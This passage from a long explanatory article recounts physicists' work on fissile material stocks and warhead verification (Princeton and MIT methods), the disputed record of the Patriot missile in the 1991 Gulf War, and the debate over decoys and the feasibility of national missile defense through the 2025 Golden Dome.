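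Hobson may also have been unusually receptive. He made the same administration dismantle about 5,000 surplus warheads that the Pentagon wanted to keep. Von Hippel also took his case to the two people behind the reprocessing plan at the Department of Energy, but they were not open to persuasion. The analysis therefore seems to have worked because a lobbyist brought it to people who controlled the budget and were willing to listen. The analysis probably deserves much of the credit for the 2007 cut but less for the end of the plan, since the Obama administration opposed reprocessing anyway.

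### Ending production and converting reactors

A treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons would stop military stocks from growing but would not by itself reduce them. Feiveson and three co-authors published an article on such a cutoff in Harvard's journal *International Security* in the winter of 1994–95.

In 2006 von Hippel attended a discussion of the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, as an American member of the Dutch delegation. Russia wanted the ban to cover only uranium enriched above 90 percent and plutonium with more than 95 percent plutonium-239. Von Hippel pointed out that the Hiroshima bomb had used uranium enriched to 80 percent. Under Russia's definition, a country could have kept making that material for weapons. In his account with Kurokawa, von Hippel recalled that the Russian expert was furious and "turned beet red".

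The Bush administration presented a draft treaty with no verification provisions. Arend Meerburg, a retired Dutch ambassador who had trained as a physicist, led IPFM in writing an alternative. According to von Hippel, the Netherlands and Japan submitted it to the conference in 2009. It gave governments a detailed text to work from, but they have still not agreed on a treaty.

Princeton's researchers also wanted reactors to stop using highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235. Engineers can convert many research reactors to fuel enriched below that level, which is not practical for a bomb. The new fuel usually needs more uranium in the same volume to keep the reactor working as before. Dan Fenstermacher, who had worked with von Hippel's group, later led the State Department's part in converting foreign research reactors.

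By 2025, countries without nuclear weapons held only about 4 metric tons of highly enriched uranium. Submarines and aircraft carriers are a larger problem because the U.S. Navy fuels their reactors with uranium from the weapons program. In 2016 von Hippel wrote a report on the technical basis for banning production of highly enriched uranium for any purpose, including naval fuel.

### The International Panel on Fissile Materials

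Von Hippel founded the panel with José Goldemberg, a Brazilian physicist who had opposed his country's nuclear program under military rule and later, as a minister, helped shut down its weapons work. During the Reagan years, von Hippel had found he had more influence in Moscow than in Washington, and he concluded that like-minded experts in several countries could achieve more together. The MacArthur Foundation agreed to fund the panel, which first met in The Hague in 2006. Many of its members had already spent time at Princeton.

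The panel's reports on reprocessing in Britain, France and Japan gave critics in each country technical arguments to use against their governments. Britain decided in 2011 to end its program, three years after the panel's report on it. But France and Japan continued theirs after similar reports, so the British decision is weak evidence of the panel's influence.

The panel is better known for its estimates of how much fissile material exists. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026) estimates that the world had about 1,810 metric tons at the beginning of 2025. Of this, 1,240 tons was highly enriched uranium that had not been used in a reactor, including about 1,100 tons in weapons or available for them. The other 570 tons was separated plutonium, most of it civilian or covered by a promise not to use it in weapons.

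| Owner | Plutonium in or available for weapons (metric tons) | Other separated plutonium (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 | 116.1, probably a misprint for 106.1 |
| United States | 38.4 | 49.4 |
| France | 6 | 99.25 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | 116.8 |
| China | 3 | 0.04 (declared for 2016) |
| India | Less than 1 | 10 |
| States without nuclear weapons | 0 | 47, including 44.4 owned by Japan |
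| World, including states not listed | About 140 | About 430 |

The figure of 116.1 tons for Russia's other plutonium is probably a misprint for 106.1. IPFM lists three parts of that stock, of 66.1, 25 and 15 tons, which add up to 106.1. Using 106.1 also brings the last column's total to about 429 tons, close to the published world total, rather than about 439.

These stocks are much larger than the world's existing warheads require. The panel has assumed that an operational warhead contains about 3 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At that rate, the roughly 12,100 warheads that existed in early 2025 contained about 36 tons of plutonium and 300 tons of highly enriched uranium, or about a quarter of the material that was in weapons or available for them. Governments could therefore rebuild much larger arsenals without making new material.

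Efforts to reduce the stocks have gone backward. Russia and the United States had agreed to dispose of a combined 68 tons of surplus weapons plutonium. In May 2025, the United States ended its program to dilute the plutonium and bury it as waste, and offered the material to industry. In October, Russia formally left the agreement. France has said that it will use material from its retired weapons to build new ones if necessary.

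### Estimating a plutonium stock

The United States and Britain have published figures for their weapons material, but estimates for most other military stocks come from outside government and often have large uncertainties, according to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*. These estimates usually start with a reactor's power and operating history.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, meaning one megawatt sustained for a day. For a 40-megawatt reactor that runs 60 percent of the year, the calculation is:

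40 megawatts × 365 days × 0.60 × 1 gram = 8,760 grams

The reactor therefore makes about 9 kilograms a year, or enough for about three warheads at 3 kilograms each. An outside analyst won't know either number exactly. The size of the cooling system gives a rough idea of the power, and satellite images of steam or warm water show when the reactor is running. Suppose the power could be off by 10 percent in either direction, and the reactor might have run for anywhere between 50 and 70 percent of the year:

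| Case | Power (megawatts) | Share of year running | Plutonium per year (kilograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 50% | 6.6 |
| Central | 40 | 60% | 8.8 |
| High | 44 | 70% | 11.2 |

The low and high cases assume that both errors go in the same direction, which is possible but unlikely if the errors are independent. The analyst can combine independent percentage errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The running time is uncertain by about 17 percent (10 percentage points out of 60). Combining this with the 10 percent error in power gives a total uncertainty of about 19 percent, or 1.7 kilograms.

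Over 20 years, errors in the estimated running time partly cancel if the analyst guesses too high in some years and too low in others, but an error in the reactor's power is the same every year and never cancels. Better information about the power is therefore more useful in the long run, even though the running time is less certain in any single year.

The central estimate for 20 years is about 175 kilograms of plutonium. Suppose the government declares only 100 kilograms. At 40 megawatts, the reactor could make that much in 2,500 days of full operation, or 34 percent of the 20 years. If satellite images show it running on about 60 percent of days, the government has to explain a gap of 75 kilograms, enough for about 25 warheads.

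The gap does not prove that the government is hiding plutonium. The reactor may have run at low power, or some of the plutonium may still be in spent fuel or have ended up in waste. Leaving fuel in the reactor longer also lowers the plutonium yield per megawatt-day, because the reactor burns some of the plutonium it has made. Inspectors could ask for operating records and take samples from the reactor's permanent structure. Neutrons gradually change trace elements in the metal or graphite, so the samples give an independent measure of how much the reactor has run.

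Governments' own reports are incomplete. China has not reported its civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency for any year since 2016, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Warhead estimates depend partly on fissile material estimates. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the public also lost official data on American and Russian forces when the New START treaty expired in February 2026.

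### Identifying a warhead without learning its design

Counting fissile material does not show whether a particular object is a warhead. In 1989, the Soviet Union let American scientists measure gamma rays from one of its warheads on a ship in the Black Sea. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the measurement could show that the warhead was there.

Publications from the experiment are probably the most precise public information about how a real nuclear weapon is built, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026). In 1990 a group that included Steve Fetter and Roald Sagdeev published simplified warhead models in Princeton's journal *Science & Global Security*. Researchers still use these models.

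New START avoided the problem by having inspectors check missiles and bombers instead of identifying warheads. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need a way to recognize them. Otherwise a government could hand over a fake and hide the real one. The fake could contain something less valuable than weapons-grade plutonium, or the right materials in a shape that would not explode.

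Inspectors could put an electronic "information barrier" between the detector and the display. The equipment would measure the warhead in detail but show only a green or red light. The inspectors would have to trust that the owner had not rigged the light, and the owner would have to trust that the inspectors had not hidden a recorder in the equipment. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a method that relied on such barriers as little as possible.

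### Princeton's zero-knowledge method

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Alexander Glaser of Princeton, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston applied the idea to warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

Inspectors first need a warhead they believe is real, such as one picked at random from a deployed missile. They then compare other warheads with it by passing neutrons through them onto tubes of gel, in which some of the neutrons leave visible bubbles. The tubes contain no electronics that anyone could rig.

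Suppose that 1,200 bubbles would form in a tube if nothing stood in front of it, but only 500 form behind the real warhead:

1. The owner secretly exposes the tube beforehand until it contains about 700 bubbles.
2. The inspectors place the tube behind the warhead they are checking and turn on the neutron beam.
3. If the warhead matches, another 500 bubbles form, for a total of about 1,200.
4. The owner prepares every tube in this way, so a matching warhead produces about 1,200 bubbles everywhere. The inspectors knew that number in advance and learn nothing about the design.

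A fake that let more neutrons through might add 600 bubbles, and the total of 1,300 would expose it. That result would also reveal something about the object, so an owner who cheats risks disclosing secrets.

Even the random variation between measurements must not reveal anything. If the owner put exactly 700 bubbles in the tube every time, only the count of the other 500 would vary, and inspectors could work out the 500 from the scatter. The number of preloaded bubbles must therefore vary randomly in the same way as the number of other bubbles.

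The owner might still prepare a special set of tubes to match a fake. To guard against this, the inspectors randomly choose which set goes behind the known warhead and which goes behind the one they are checking. The owner then has a one-in-two chance of getting the right match in each round, and a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding five times in a row. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence after five rounds at 95 percent.

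The 2014 results came from calculations. Sébastien Philippe built the first working version with Goldston, Glaser and the physicist Francesco d'Errico. They used seven bubble detectors and a covered arrangement of aluminum and steel cubes in place of a warhead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of one matching object and four fakes.

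The matching object passed. The test clearly detected a mirror image of the pattern, a version with an extra steel cube, and one missing a steel cube. The result was less clear when the team replaced one steel cube with aluminum. A genuine object would produce a result at least that unusual about once in 77 tests, so the team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated measurements for differences that small.

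The experiment showed that the comparison works, but it tested only simple objects from one angle at one neutron energy, and it used no plutonium or uranium. High-energy neutrons are poor at telling isotopes apart, so a fake with the right shape and a well-chosen substitute material might pass. Researchers have proposed adding measurements at other neutron energies to catch such fakes.

### The MIT alternative

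Kemp, by then a professor at MIT, proposed another method in 2016 with Areg Danagoulian and two colleagues. It relies on each isotope absorbing gamma rays at its own particular energies. A beam passes through the warhead and then hits a foil containing the same isotopes, in amounts that only the owner knows. A detector measures the gamma rays that the foil emits. If the warhead contains more of an isotope, less radiation at that isotope's energies reaches the foil, and the signal is weaker. Without knowing what is in the foil, inspectors cannot work out the warhead's contents from the signal. They can only check whether the warhead being inspected gives the same signal as a known warhead.

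*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) reports a test of the method on plates of depleted uranium in plastic, with lead replacing uranium in the fakes. The lead matched the uranium's mass per unit area to within 1 percent, so an ordinary X-ray would probably have missed the substitution. The method detected all four fakes, including one in which only half of the uranium had been replaced, and accepted the matching object.

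Each measurement took about an hour, but the same equipment would need thousands of times longer for some realistic plutonium warheads. The team estimated that a special facility costing about $5 million could check a thick uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle, and the most difficult plutonium design in about five hours.

The MIT method identifies isotopes better than the original Princeton method but protects secrets less well, because inspectors see an encrypted measurement instead of a result they could have predicted. In March 2026, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt examined part of this problem by reconstructing simple layered spheres from 1,030 simulated single-number measurements. They left out the secret foil and assumed that the object was perfectly round with a known center, so their work does not show that inspectors could copy a real warhead. It suggests, however,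 that a treaty should limit the number of measurements. Inspectors want several viewing angles to catch fakes with the wrong shape, but each additional angle gives them more information about the design.

Danagoulian's group also developed a version that uses slow neutrons. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) first showed it in simulations. The latest version, described in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), does the measurement without digital electronics. It uses about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carry the potentially sensitive signal.

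The device counts neutrons that arrive during two short periods. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs the neutrons that arrive in one period but not those in the other, so the ratio of the two counts depends on how much uranium-235 is present. Kowitt and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium. A difference that large would occur by chance in about one in a billion tests.

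This comparison was easy because depleted uranium contains very little uranium-235. The team has not tested plutonium, realistic warhead shapes or fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. They based the result on two days when the neutron source was stable, because its output had varied by more than 15 percent on another day. A device with simple parts still requires trust, because someone could swap a part during manufacture or shipping.

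### Waiting for a treaty

Both methods now work on test objects, but university researchers cannot try them on real warheads. Vavrek and his colleagues wrote that the weapons laboratories would have to judge whether any such method was useful and secure. Some cooperation with the national laboratories has begun. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2014 exercise in which specialists from Sandia and Los Alamos reviewed the Princeton proposal. The MIT team tested its 2026 device at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

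In APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, from 2015, Goldston described his situation as "wait and hurry up", reversing the army complaint "hurry up and wait". No treaty has replaced New START, and no country has tried to confirm that another has dismantled its warheads under an arms control agreement.

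## What MIT physicists found about missile defense

Above the atmosphere, a balloon and a nuclear warhead released together at the same speed follow the same path, because gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally and there is no air to slow the balloon. Hans Bethe of Cornell and Richard Garwin of IBM used this fact to argue against missile defense in a 1968 article in *Scientific American*. Physicists at MIT later examined how well real defenses worked.

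### Decoys in space

A long-range warhead coasts through space for about 20 minutes, which gives a defense more time than any other part of the flight. An attacker can also release decoys during that time. A thin balloon coated with metal reflects radar and weighs far less than a warhead, so one missile can carry dozens of them. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. The defense then has to pick out the balloon that holds the warhead, or shoot at all of them.

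When the objects re-enter the atmosphere, air resistance slows the balloons and they burn up while the warhead keeps going, so radar can readily tell them apart, as Time's *The ABM* explained. But by then the warhead is only about a minute from its target. An interceptor that waits that long can protect a small area near its launcher, such as a missile field, but not a continent.

Supporters of a missile defense against China assumed that the first Chinese missiles would be too primitive to carry decoys. Bethe answered that the Chinese would design their missiles knowing roughly what the American defense could do. According to *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025), Garwin also expected a defense to provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles.

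### The Patriot's shrinking success rate

The Patriot, an Army antiaircraft missile that engineers had adapted to stop short-range missiles, was the first missile defense used in combat. It met its targets inside the atmosphere, usually about 10 kilometers up, so it did not have to deal with balloon decoys. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. About 80 landed in or near the two countries, and Patriot crews fired at roughly 44 of them.

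Iraqi engineers had doubled the Scud's range by cutting its warhead from about 1,000 to 300 kilograms and lengthening its fuel tanks. The longer missile was less stable and came down faster, and it usually broke up during its descent. The warhead often corkscrewed ahead of a stream of debris, which accidentally acted as decoys by giving the Patriot's radar many false targets.

The Army said at first that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, or 96 percent. It lowered the figure to 69 percent in May 1991 and 59 percent in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). The 59 percent figure combined a rate of over 70 percent in Saudi Arabia with one of over 40 percent in Israel.

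Theodore Postol, who had moved from Stanford to MIT, started the public dispute with an article in *International Security* in the winter of 1991–92. He compared damage in Israel before and after the Patriots arrived and found that it had increased. The increase was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a defense that stopped nearly everything. Postol knew how the Pentagon handled such questions from advising the head of the Navy on weapons technology. His April 1992 testimony to a House committee, *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol 1992), introduced television news footage as evidence.

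### Measuring a miss on television

Camera crews in Riyadh, Dhahran and Tel Aviv had filmed many of the engagements at night, often from their hotels. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) analyzed 33 attempts by individual Patriots to hit a Scud, about 38 percent of all the attempts in the war. These came from only 18 engagements because Patriot crews usually fired two or more missiles at each Scud.

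The footage had obvious weaknesses. Nobody had recorded the cameras' exact positions or lens settings, and operators moved the cameras by hand. The cameras took only 30 pictures a second, and a Scud at that height moved about 70 meters between pictures. A Patriot had to explode within about 10 meters of the warhead to destroy it, so the video could not show whether a close explosion was close enough.

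It could still show a large miss. Air friction stops the hot gas from a Patriot's explosion almost at once, so the fireball hangs in the sky and provides a fixed point. Lewis and Postol used it like this:

1. They found the first picture in which the fireball appeared and measured the distance on the screen between its center and the Scud.
2. They measured how far the Scud moved on the screen from one picture to the next.
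3. They divided the first distance by the second.

The ratio is useful because a camera filming at an angle shortens both distances by the same proportion if both lie along the Scud's path. If the fireball is off the path, the Patriot has missed anyway. The explosion could have happened at any moment since the previous picture, so the error in the first distance is at most the distance the Scud travels between pictures.

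On January 26, 1991, for example, the first of two Patriots exploded over Riyadh about nine jumps behind its Scud. Subtracting one jump for uncertainty leaves a miss of about eight jumps, or about 560 meters if each jump was 70 meters. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a "clear miss" only if the ratio was at least about three, and the average ratio was about ten.

The Patriot clearly missed in 25 of the 33 attempts. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud on the screen, so the Patriot might have hit it. The analysts then saw the warhead continue downward in four of these cases, an explosion on the ground in two, and both in the remaining two. They found no clear example of a Patriot destroying a warhead in the air.

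The physicists thought a Patriot had hit a Scud on January 25, striking the missile's body behind the warhead. The Scud came out of a fireball much brighter than before, flared and seemed to break up. But a flash lit the ground 4.23 seconds later, about when the warhead should have landed. Another Scud arrived shortly afterward and demolished a six-story building that belonged to the Saudi Interior Ministry, killing one person and injuring about 30. The Patriot chasing it exploded in the sky 1.1 seconds after the Scud hit the ground.

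At least five other Patriots dived into the ground and exploded. The videos covered too few engagements to establish the true success rate, but Lewis and Postol thought it was very low and might have been zero.

### What the Army's evidence looked like

The Army had less evidence than its percentages suggested. Most Patriot units had no data recorders, apparently because of concern that the recorders might cause malfunctions. In Saudi Arabia, one Army engineer investigated about a third of the engagements days or weeks later, by which time people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris.

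The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had access to the classified files. In September 1992 it reviewed the cases in which the Army was most confident that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled a warhead, about 11 in all, or a quarter of all engagements. The auditors found strong evidence for only about four. The Patriot program's chief engineer told them that the system would record a kill even if a Patriot exploded at up to six times the distance needed to destroy its target.

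The Army had also counted the absence of ground damage as evidence of success, although its searches had been incomplete. It could therefore have credited the Patriot with stopping a warhead that had fallen in the desert and left a crater nobody found.

Congress never agreed on a verdict. Sullivan and colleagues observed that the committee's April 1992 hearing left the public more confused about what should have been a simple question of fact. Subcommittee staff later found little evidence of more than a few successes, but the full committee did not adopt their draft report.

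Moshe Arens, Israel's wartime defense minister, and Dan Shomron, its military chief of staff, said in 1993 interviews that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. They had access to Israeli studies that relied on prompt inspections of the impact sites. Their statements are strong evidence about the roughly 16 engagements in Israel, but little evidence about the roughly 28 in Saudi Arabia.

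### The manufacturer's reply

Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, argued that ordinary television video was too slow to show whether an interception had succeeded. The physicist Peter Zimmerman tried to support this claim with a calculation. He assumed that a Patriot's fireball was eight meters across, used that size to estimate distances in the videos, and concluded that most of the apparent misses were too close to judge. But the fireballs were probably about ten times that size, which would make the misses about ten times larger than he estimated. Zimmerman had also compared a distance shortened by the camera's angle with the full 70-meter jump between video frames.

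The American Physical Society's public affairs panel appointed six physicists in 1993 to examine the dispute, and they published their review in 1999. Jeremiah Sullivan of the University of Illinois led the group, which included scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore. They checked the method without measuring the videos again and found that it correctly identified clear misses. Their one substantial correction concerned the glow of the falling warheads, which Lewis and Postol had attributed to air friction. The reviewers thought something must also have been burning.

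The review was not completely independent, because Dan Fenstermacher, one of its authors, had given Lewis and Postol technical comments on their 1993 paper. But readers can check the central step of its argument with simple arithmetic. If Patriots had succeeded in 59 percent of 44 engagements, there were about 26 successes and 18 failures. By then Lewis and Postol had judged 27 to 29 engagements, including some with less complete footage, and counted at least 26 failures. The two counts could not both be right, even if every engagement missing from the videos had been a success.

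The reviewers also tried counting only the 19 cases with extensive damage or a flash on the ground. All 19 were failures, still one more than the Army's total for the whole war. The Army had counted two successes in which it thought a Patriot had only pushed the warhead off course, and such a warhead could still have exploded on the ground. If those two were among the 19, the counts would no longer strictly contradict each other, but all but one of the other 25 engagements would have had to succeed.

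Zimmerman and two Raytheon engineers objected in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999), which the journal published without its usual full peer review. They accepted eight of the 29 failures because those Scuds had caused heavy damage. But the evidence for 12 others was mainly flashes on the ground, and they argued that a falling missile could make a flash without exploding. By the reviewers' own figures, an intact Scud hit the ground with about 2,300 million joules of energy, twice as much as its explosive released.

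This is their best technical point, but it applies only to the Scuds that stayed intact, and most broke up on the way down. A detached warhead had about a sixth of the empty missile's mass, so at the same speed it carried about a sixth of the kinetic energy. That would be around 390 million joules, or a third of what the explosive released.

Stein and colleagues also reported that searchers had found Scud debris with holes from Patriot fragments, including debris from two engagements in which the videos showed only clear misses. If so, the video method can mistake hits for misses. Stein and colleagues suggested that the method oversimplified the angles at which the missiles met. But the Army has kept its scores for individual Scuds secret, so outsiders cannot match the debris with the footage. A hole in a missile's body also doesn't show that the warhead was disabled. Lewis and Postol (2000),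 in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, defended the review's conclusions.

The evidence is good enough to reject the Army's 59 percent success rate, but it does not establish that the rate was zero. In the 1993 annual report *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Defense & Arms Control Studies Program*, the program's director, Harvey Sapolsky, called the MIT work "the definitive analysis". That was premature, because the argument continued for another six years and the footage did not cover more than a third of the engagements.

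### Ten warheads and two shots each

A missile defense can have a high success rate for each interceptor and still let a warhead through. Suppose ten warheads are on their way, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. With one interceptor for each warhead, the chance of stopping all ten is:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, or about 11 percent

A second interceptor helps a great deal if its chance of missing has nothing to do with the first one's. Both miss with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so the defense stops each warhead with a probability of 96 percent. The chance of stopping all ten is then:

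0.96^10 ≈ 0.665, or about 66 percent

Unlike two coin tosses, two interceptors that use the same radar and software may not be independent in this way. If the radar mistakes a balloon for the warhead, both interceptors can go to the balloon, and a third would too. The last column below shows the results if there is a one-in-five chance that the decoys fool the whole system. When they don't, each interceptor independently has the same 80 percent chance of success.

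| Interceptors per warhead | Total interceptors | Chance of stopping all ten, no decoys | Chance of stopping all ten, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11% | 9% |
| 2 | 20 | 66% | 53% |
| 3 | 30 | 92% | 74% |
| 4 | 40 | 98% | 79% |

Buying more interceptors can bring the defender's chance of success arbitrarily close to 100 percent if there are no decoys, but never above 80 percent if there are. When the system fails, all ten warheads get through.

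Decoys can also use up the interceptors. Suppose the attacker sends 90 balloons with the ten warheads, and the defender cannot tell them apart. If the defender fires 40 interceptors, each at a different object, on average four will be aimed at warheads and about three will destroy them.

The Gulf War gave some evidence that several interceptors can fail for the same reason. On February 11, four Patriots in a row missed one Scud over Tel Aviv. The smoke trail of the last one showed it turning to chase the warhead, so the system had apparently sent it to the wrong place. Critics of the video analysis were right, though, that counting misses by individual Patriots doesn't directly measure the defense's success rate. If a crew fires four Patriots and only the last destroys the Scud, three-quarters of them have missed but the defense has still succeeded. The reviewers therefore compared results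 for whole engagements.

### The Countermeasures study

In the late 1990s the Clinton administration planned a national defense against a few long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea. Its interceptors would carry a "kill vehicle" that found the warhead in space with infrared sensors and rammed it. In April 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT's Security Studies Program published *Countermeasures*, a study of how such a country could defeat the system. Andrew Sessler, a former director of the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, chaired the group of 11 authors, which included Garwin, Postol, George Lewis, Steve Fetter, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright.

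The authors assumed that the system would work as well as the laws of physics allowed, which meant they did not need to know its secret specifications. They also limited the attacker to simple technology and worked through three methods in detail:

- An attacker with biological or chemical weapons could divide them among a hundred or more small bomblets and release these soon after the missile's engines stopped. The defense would have far too many targets.
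- An attacker with a nuclear warhead could hide it in a metal-coated balloon and release it with many empty ones. Small heaters could give the balloons different temperatures, so that the warhead's warmth would not stand out.
- The attacker could instead surround the warhead with a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen. The kill vehicle's infrared sensors would then detect it too late to steer into it.

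The group concluded that any country able to build a long-range missile and a warhead for it could also build these countermeasures. American intelligence agencies had similarly judged in 1999 that countries such as North Korea and Iran could develop countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

The study was stronger on physics than on what a particular country would manage to build. A calculation can show that a balloon will hide a warhead from a certain kind of sensor, but not that North Korean engineers would get 20 balloons to inflate properly on their first attempt. But a defender who relied on the attacker's engineers failing would risk losing a city if they succeeded.

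### The flight-test dispute

The Pentagon tested an early kill vehicle's sensor in June 1997 by flying it past a mock warhead and nine decoys. Nira Schwartz, an engineer who had worked on software for the contractor TRW, had already accused the company in a lawsuit of exaggerating how well its program could pick out the warhead. Postol studied documents from her case. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that the test had shown the sensor could not tell the warhead from the decoys, and that the contractors and the Pentagon had misrepresented the data to hide this. The Pentagon responded by classifying his letter.

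The General Accounting Office found in two 2002 reports that the sensor's cooling system had not worked properly and that the sensor had often detected objects that weren't there. The contractors had first described its performance as excellent, but by April 1998 they had disclosed the main problems to the government in writing. That weakened the charge of a cover-up and also showed that early public accounts of the test had been too favorable.

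The auditors found a weakness in an expert review that the Pentagon had cited in its defense. The reviewers, who included scientists from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had found the software well designed. But they had relied on data that the contractors had already processed rather than the raw measurements, so they could not tell whether the contractors had chosen the data fairly.

Postol accused the Lincoln scientists of helping to conceal fraud and demanded that MIT investigate its own laboratory, which also helped sponsor his program. In 2002, a preliminary inquiry recommended a full investigation, but the Defense Department refused to let MIT's investigators see the classified material. After years of deadlock, MIT and the department agreed on outside investigators, who found no research misconduct. Meanwhile, a court had dismissed Schwartz's lawsuit because the government said a trial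 would expose state secrets.

Nobody proved fraud, and Postol's accusation against the Lincoln scientists failed. His technical complaint had more support, since the auditors confirmed that the sensor had performed poorly. But the sensor's cooling system was broken, so this one test is a poor guide to what a working sensor could do. The *Countermeasures* study is better evidence on that question because it didn't depend on a particular piece of hardware.

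Later tests did not settle whether the defense could tell warheads from decoys either. When the Pentagon first tried to hit a target in space, in October 1999, it used a single decoy balloon that was much brighter than the mock warhead. In 2002 it began classifying details of the decoys in its tests, so outside analysts could no longer judge how hard each test was.

### The case for a leaky defense

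Defenders of these systems can accept the arithmetic but reject the standard that a defense must stop every warhead. If one interceptor with an 80 percent chance of success is fired at each of ten warheads, the chance of stopping all ten is only 11 percent, but the defense stops eight on average. *In Defense of Missile Defense*, a post on the military history blog Naval Gazing, argues that a system that stops half of the incoming missiles halves the number of deaths. The number of lives saved would depend on where the missiles were going, but saving a city would be an enormous benefit.

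A defense could also deter a weak attacker. A government with ten missiles could no longer be sure that launching one or two would do any damage, and it would still face retaliation. Decoys add weight and need testing, and a country that has rarely flown a long-range missile may not trust them. Radars and infrared sensors that observe the same objects from several directions may pick out differences that one sensor would miss.

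Stein and colleagues argued in 1999 that the Gulf War dispute no longer mattered, because the Patriot had already gone through two major upgrades. Later combat partly supports them. Ukraine has shot down Russian ballistic missiles with newer Patriots, and Israel said it intercepted most of the missiles Iran fired at it in June 2025. Most of these successes were against shorter-range missiles, and the governments that reported them had reasons to make their defenses look good. The interceptions show that a defense can hit a fast missile, but they are weaker evidence that it could find a nuclear warhead among decoy balloons in space.

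The argument for partial protection also depends on the attacker not enlarging its arsenal. If a rival with 300 warheads expects a defense to stop half, it can build 300 more so that 300 still get through. Russia and China can afford to do this, so the case for a limited defense is strongest against North Korea.

### The 2025 report and the Golden Dome

The American Physical Society returned to the subject in March 2025 with *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a report by a group led by Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois. The group considered the case most favorable to the defense, a small North Korean attack, and looked 15 years ahead. It concluded that the existing American system was unlikely to be reliable even against that attack, partly because nobody had solved the problem of decoys.

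The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and has hit its target in a little over half of its tests since 1999. If commanders fired four interceptors at each object that looked like a warhead, they would run out after 11 objects, so one missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing decoy balloons could use up the whole supply.

A defense can avoid the decoys by destroying a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. Garwin recommended this in 2000 as a better approach to North Korea. But the engines of a modern solid-fuel missile burn for only about three minutes, so the interceptor has to be close by. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth every hour and a half, and at any given moment most are too far away to reach the missile. The 2025 report estimated that stopping ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles launched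 in quick succession would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors.

President Trump had ordered a much larger defense in January 2025, five weeks before the report came out. The program, now called the Golden Dome, is meant to protect the country from Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones, and includes interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion, be finished in about three years and stop close to 100 percent of missiles. If the physicists' estimate is right, a defense against even a few dozen missiles launched together from one region would need tens of thousands of interceptors, which would burn up in the atmosphere after several years and need replacing.

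### What the critics changed

The decoy argument had its greatest success early, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to strict limits on missile defenses. The Army declared its one permitted site, in North Dakota, fully operational in September 1975 and closed it within months. Physicists can claim only part of the credit, because cost and the fear of a new arms race also counted against such systems. They can also claim only part of the credit for the fate of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which thousands of physicists had pledged to boycott and which never put a weapon in orbit.

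In September 2000, President Clinton left the decision whether to deploy the national system to his successor. He mentioned unanswered questions about countermeasures, the subject of the study by MIT and the Union of Concerned Scientists. But two interceptors had also missed their targets that year, Russia opposed the system, and an election was two months away. President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and, in 2004, began installing interceptors, although nobody had shown that they could deal with the balloons described in the study.

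The Patriot work had a smaller but clearer effect. It helped make the Army's claim of a 96 percent success rate untenable, though the Army never gave up its claim of 59 percent. By 1993, the Army was reportedly sending Patriots to Kuwait with digital recorders attached.

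## Advocacy, independence and the influence of funders

Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin criticized missile defense in public while they advised the government on how to build it. They thought a scientist could do both. Others wanted experts either to stay out of political fights or to choose a goal and campaign for it openly. All of them needed money, and historians have recently asked whether funders influenced the advice they paid for.

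### The neutral adviser

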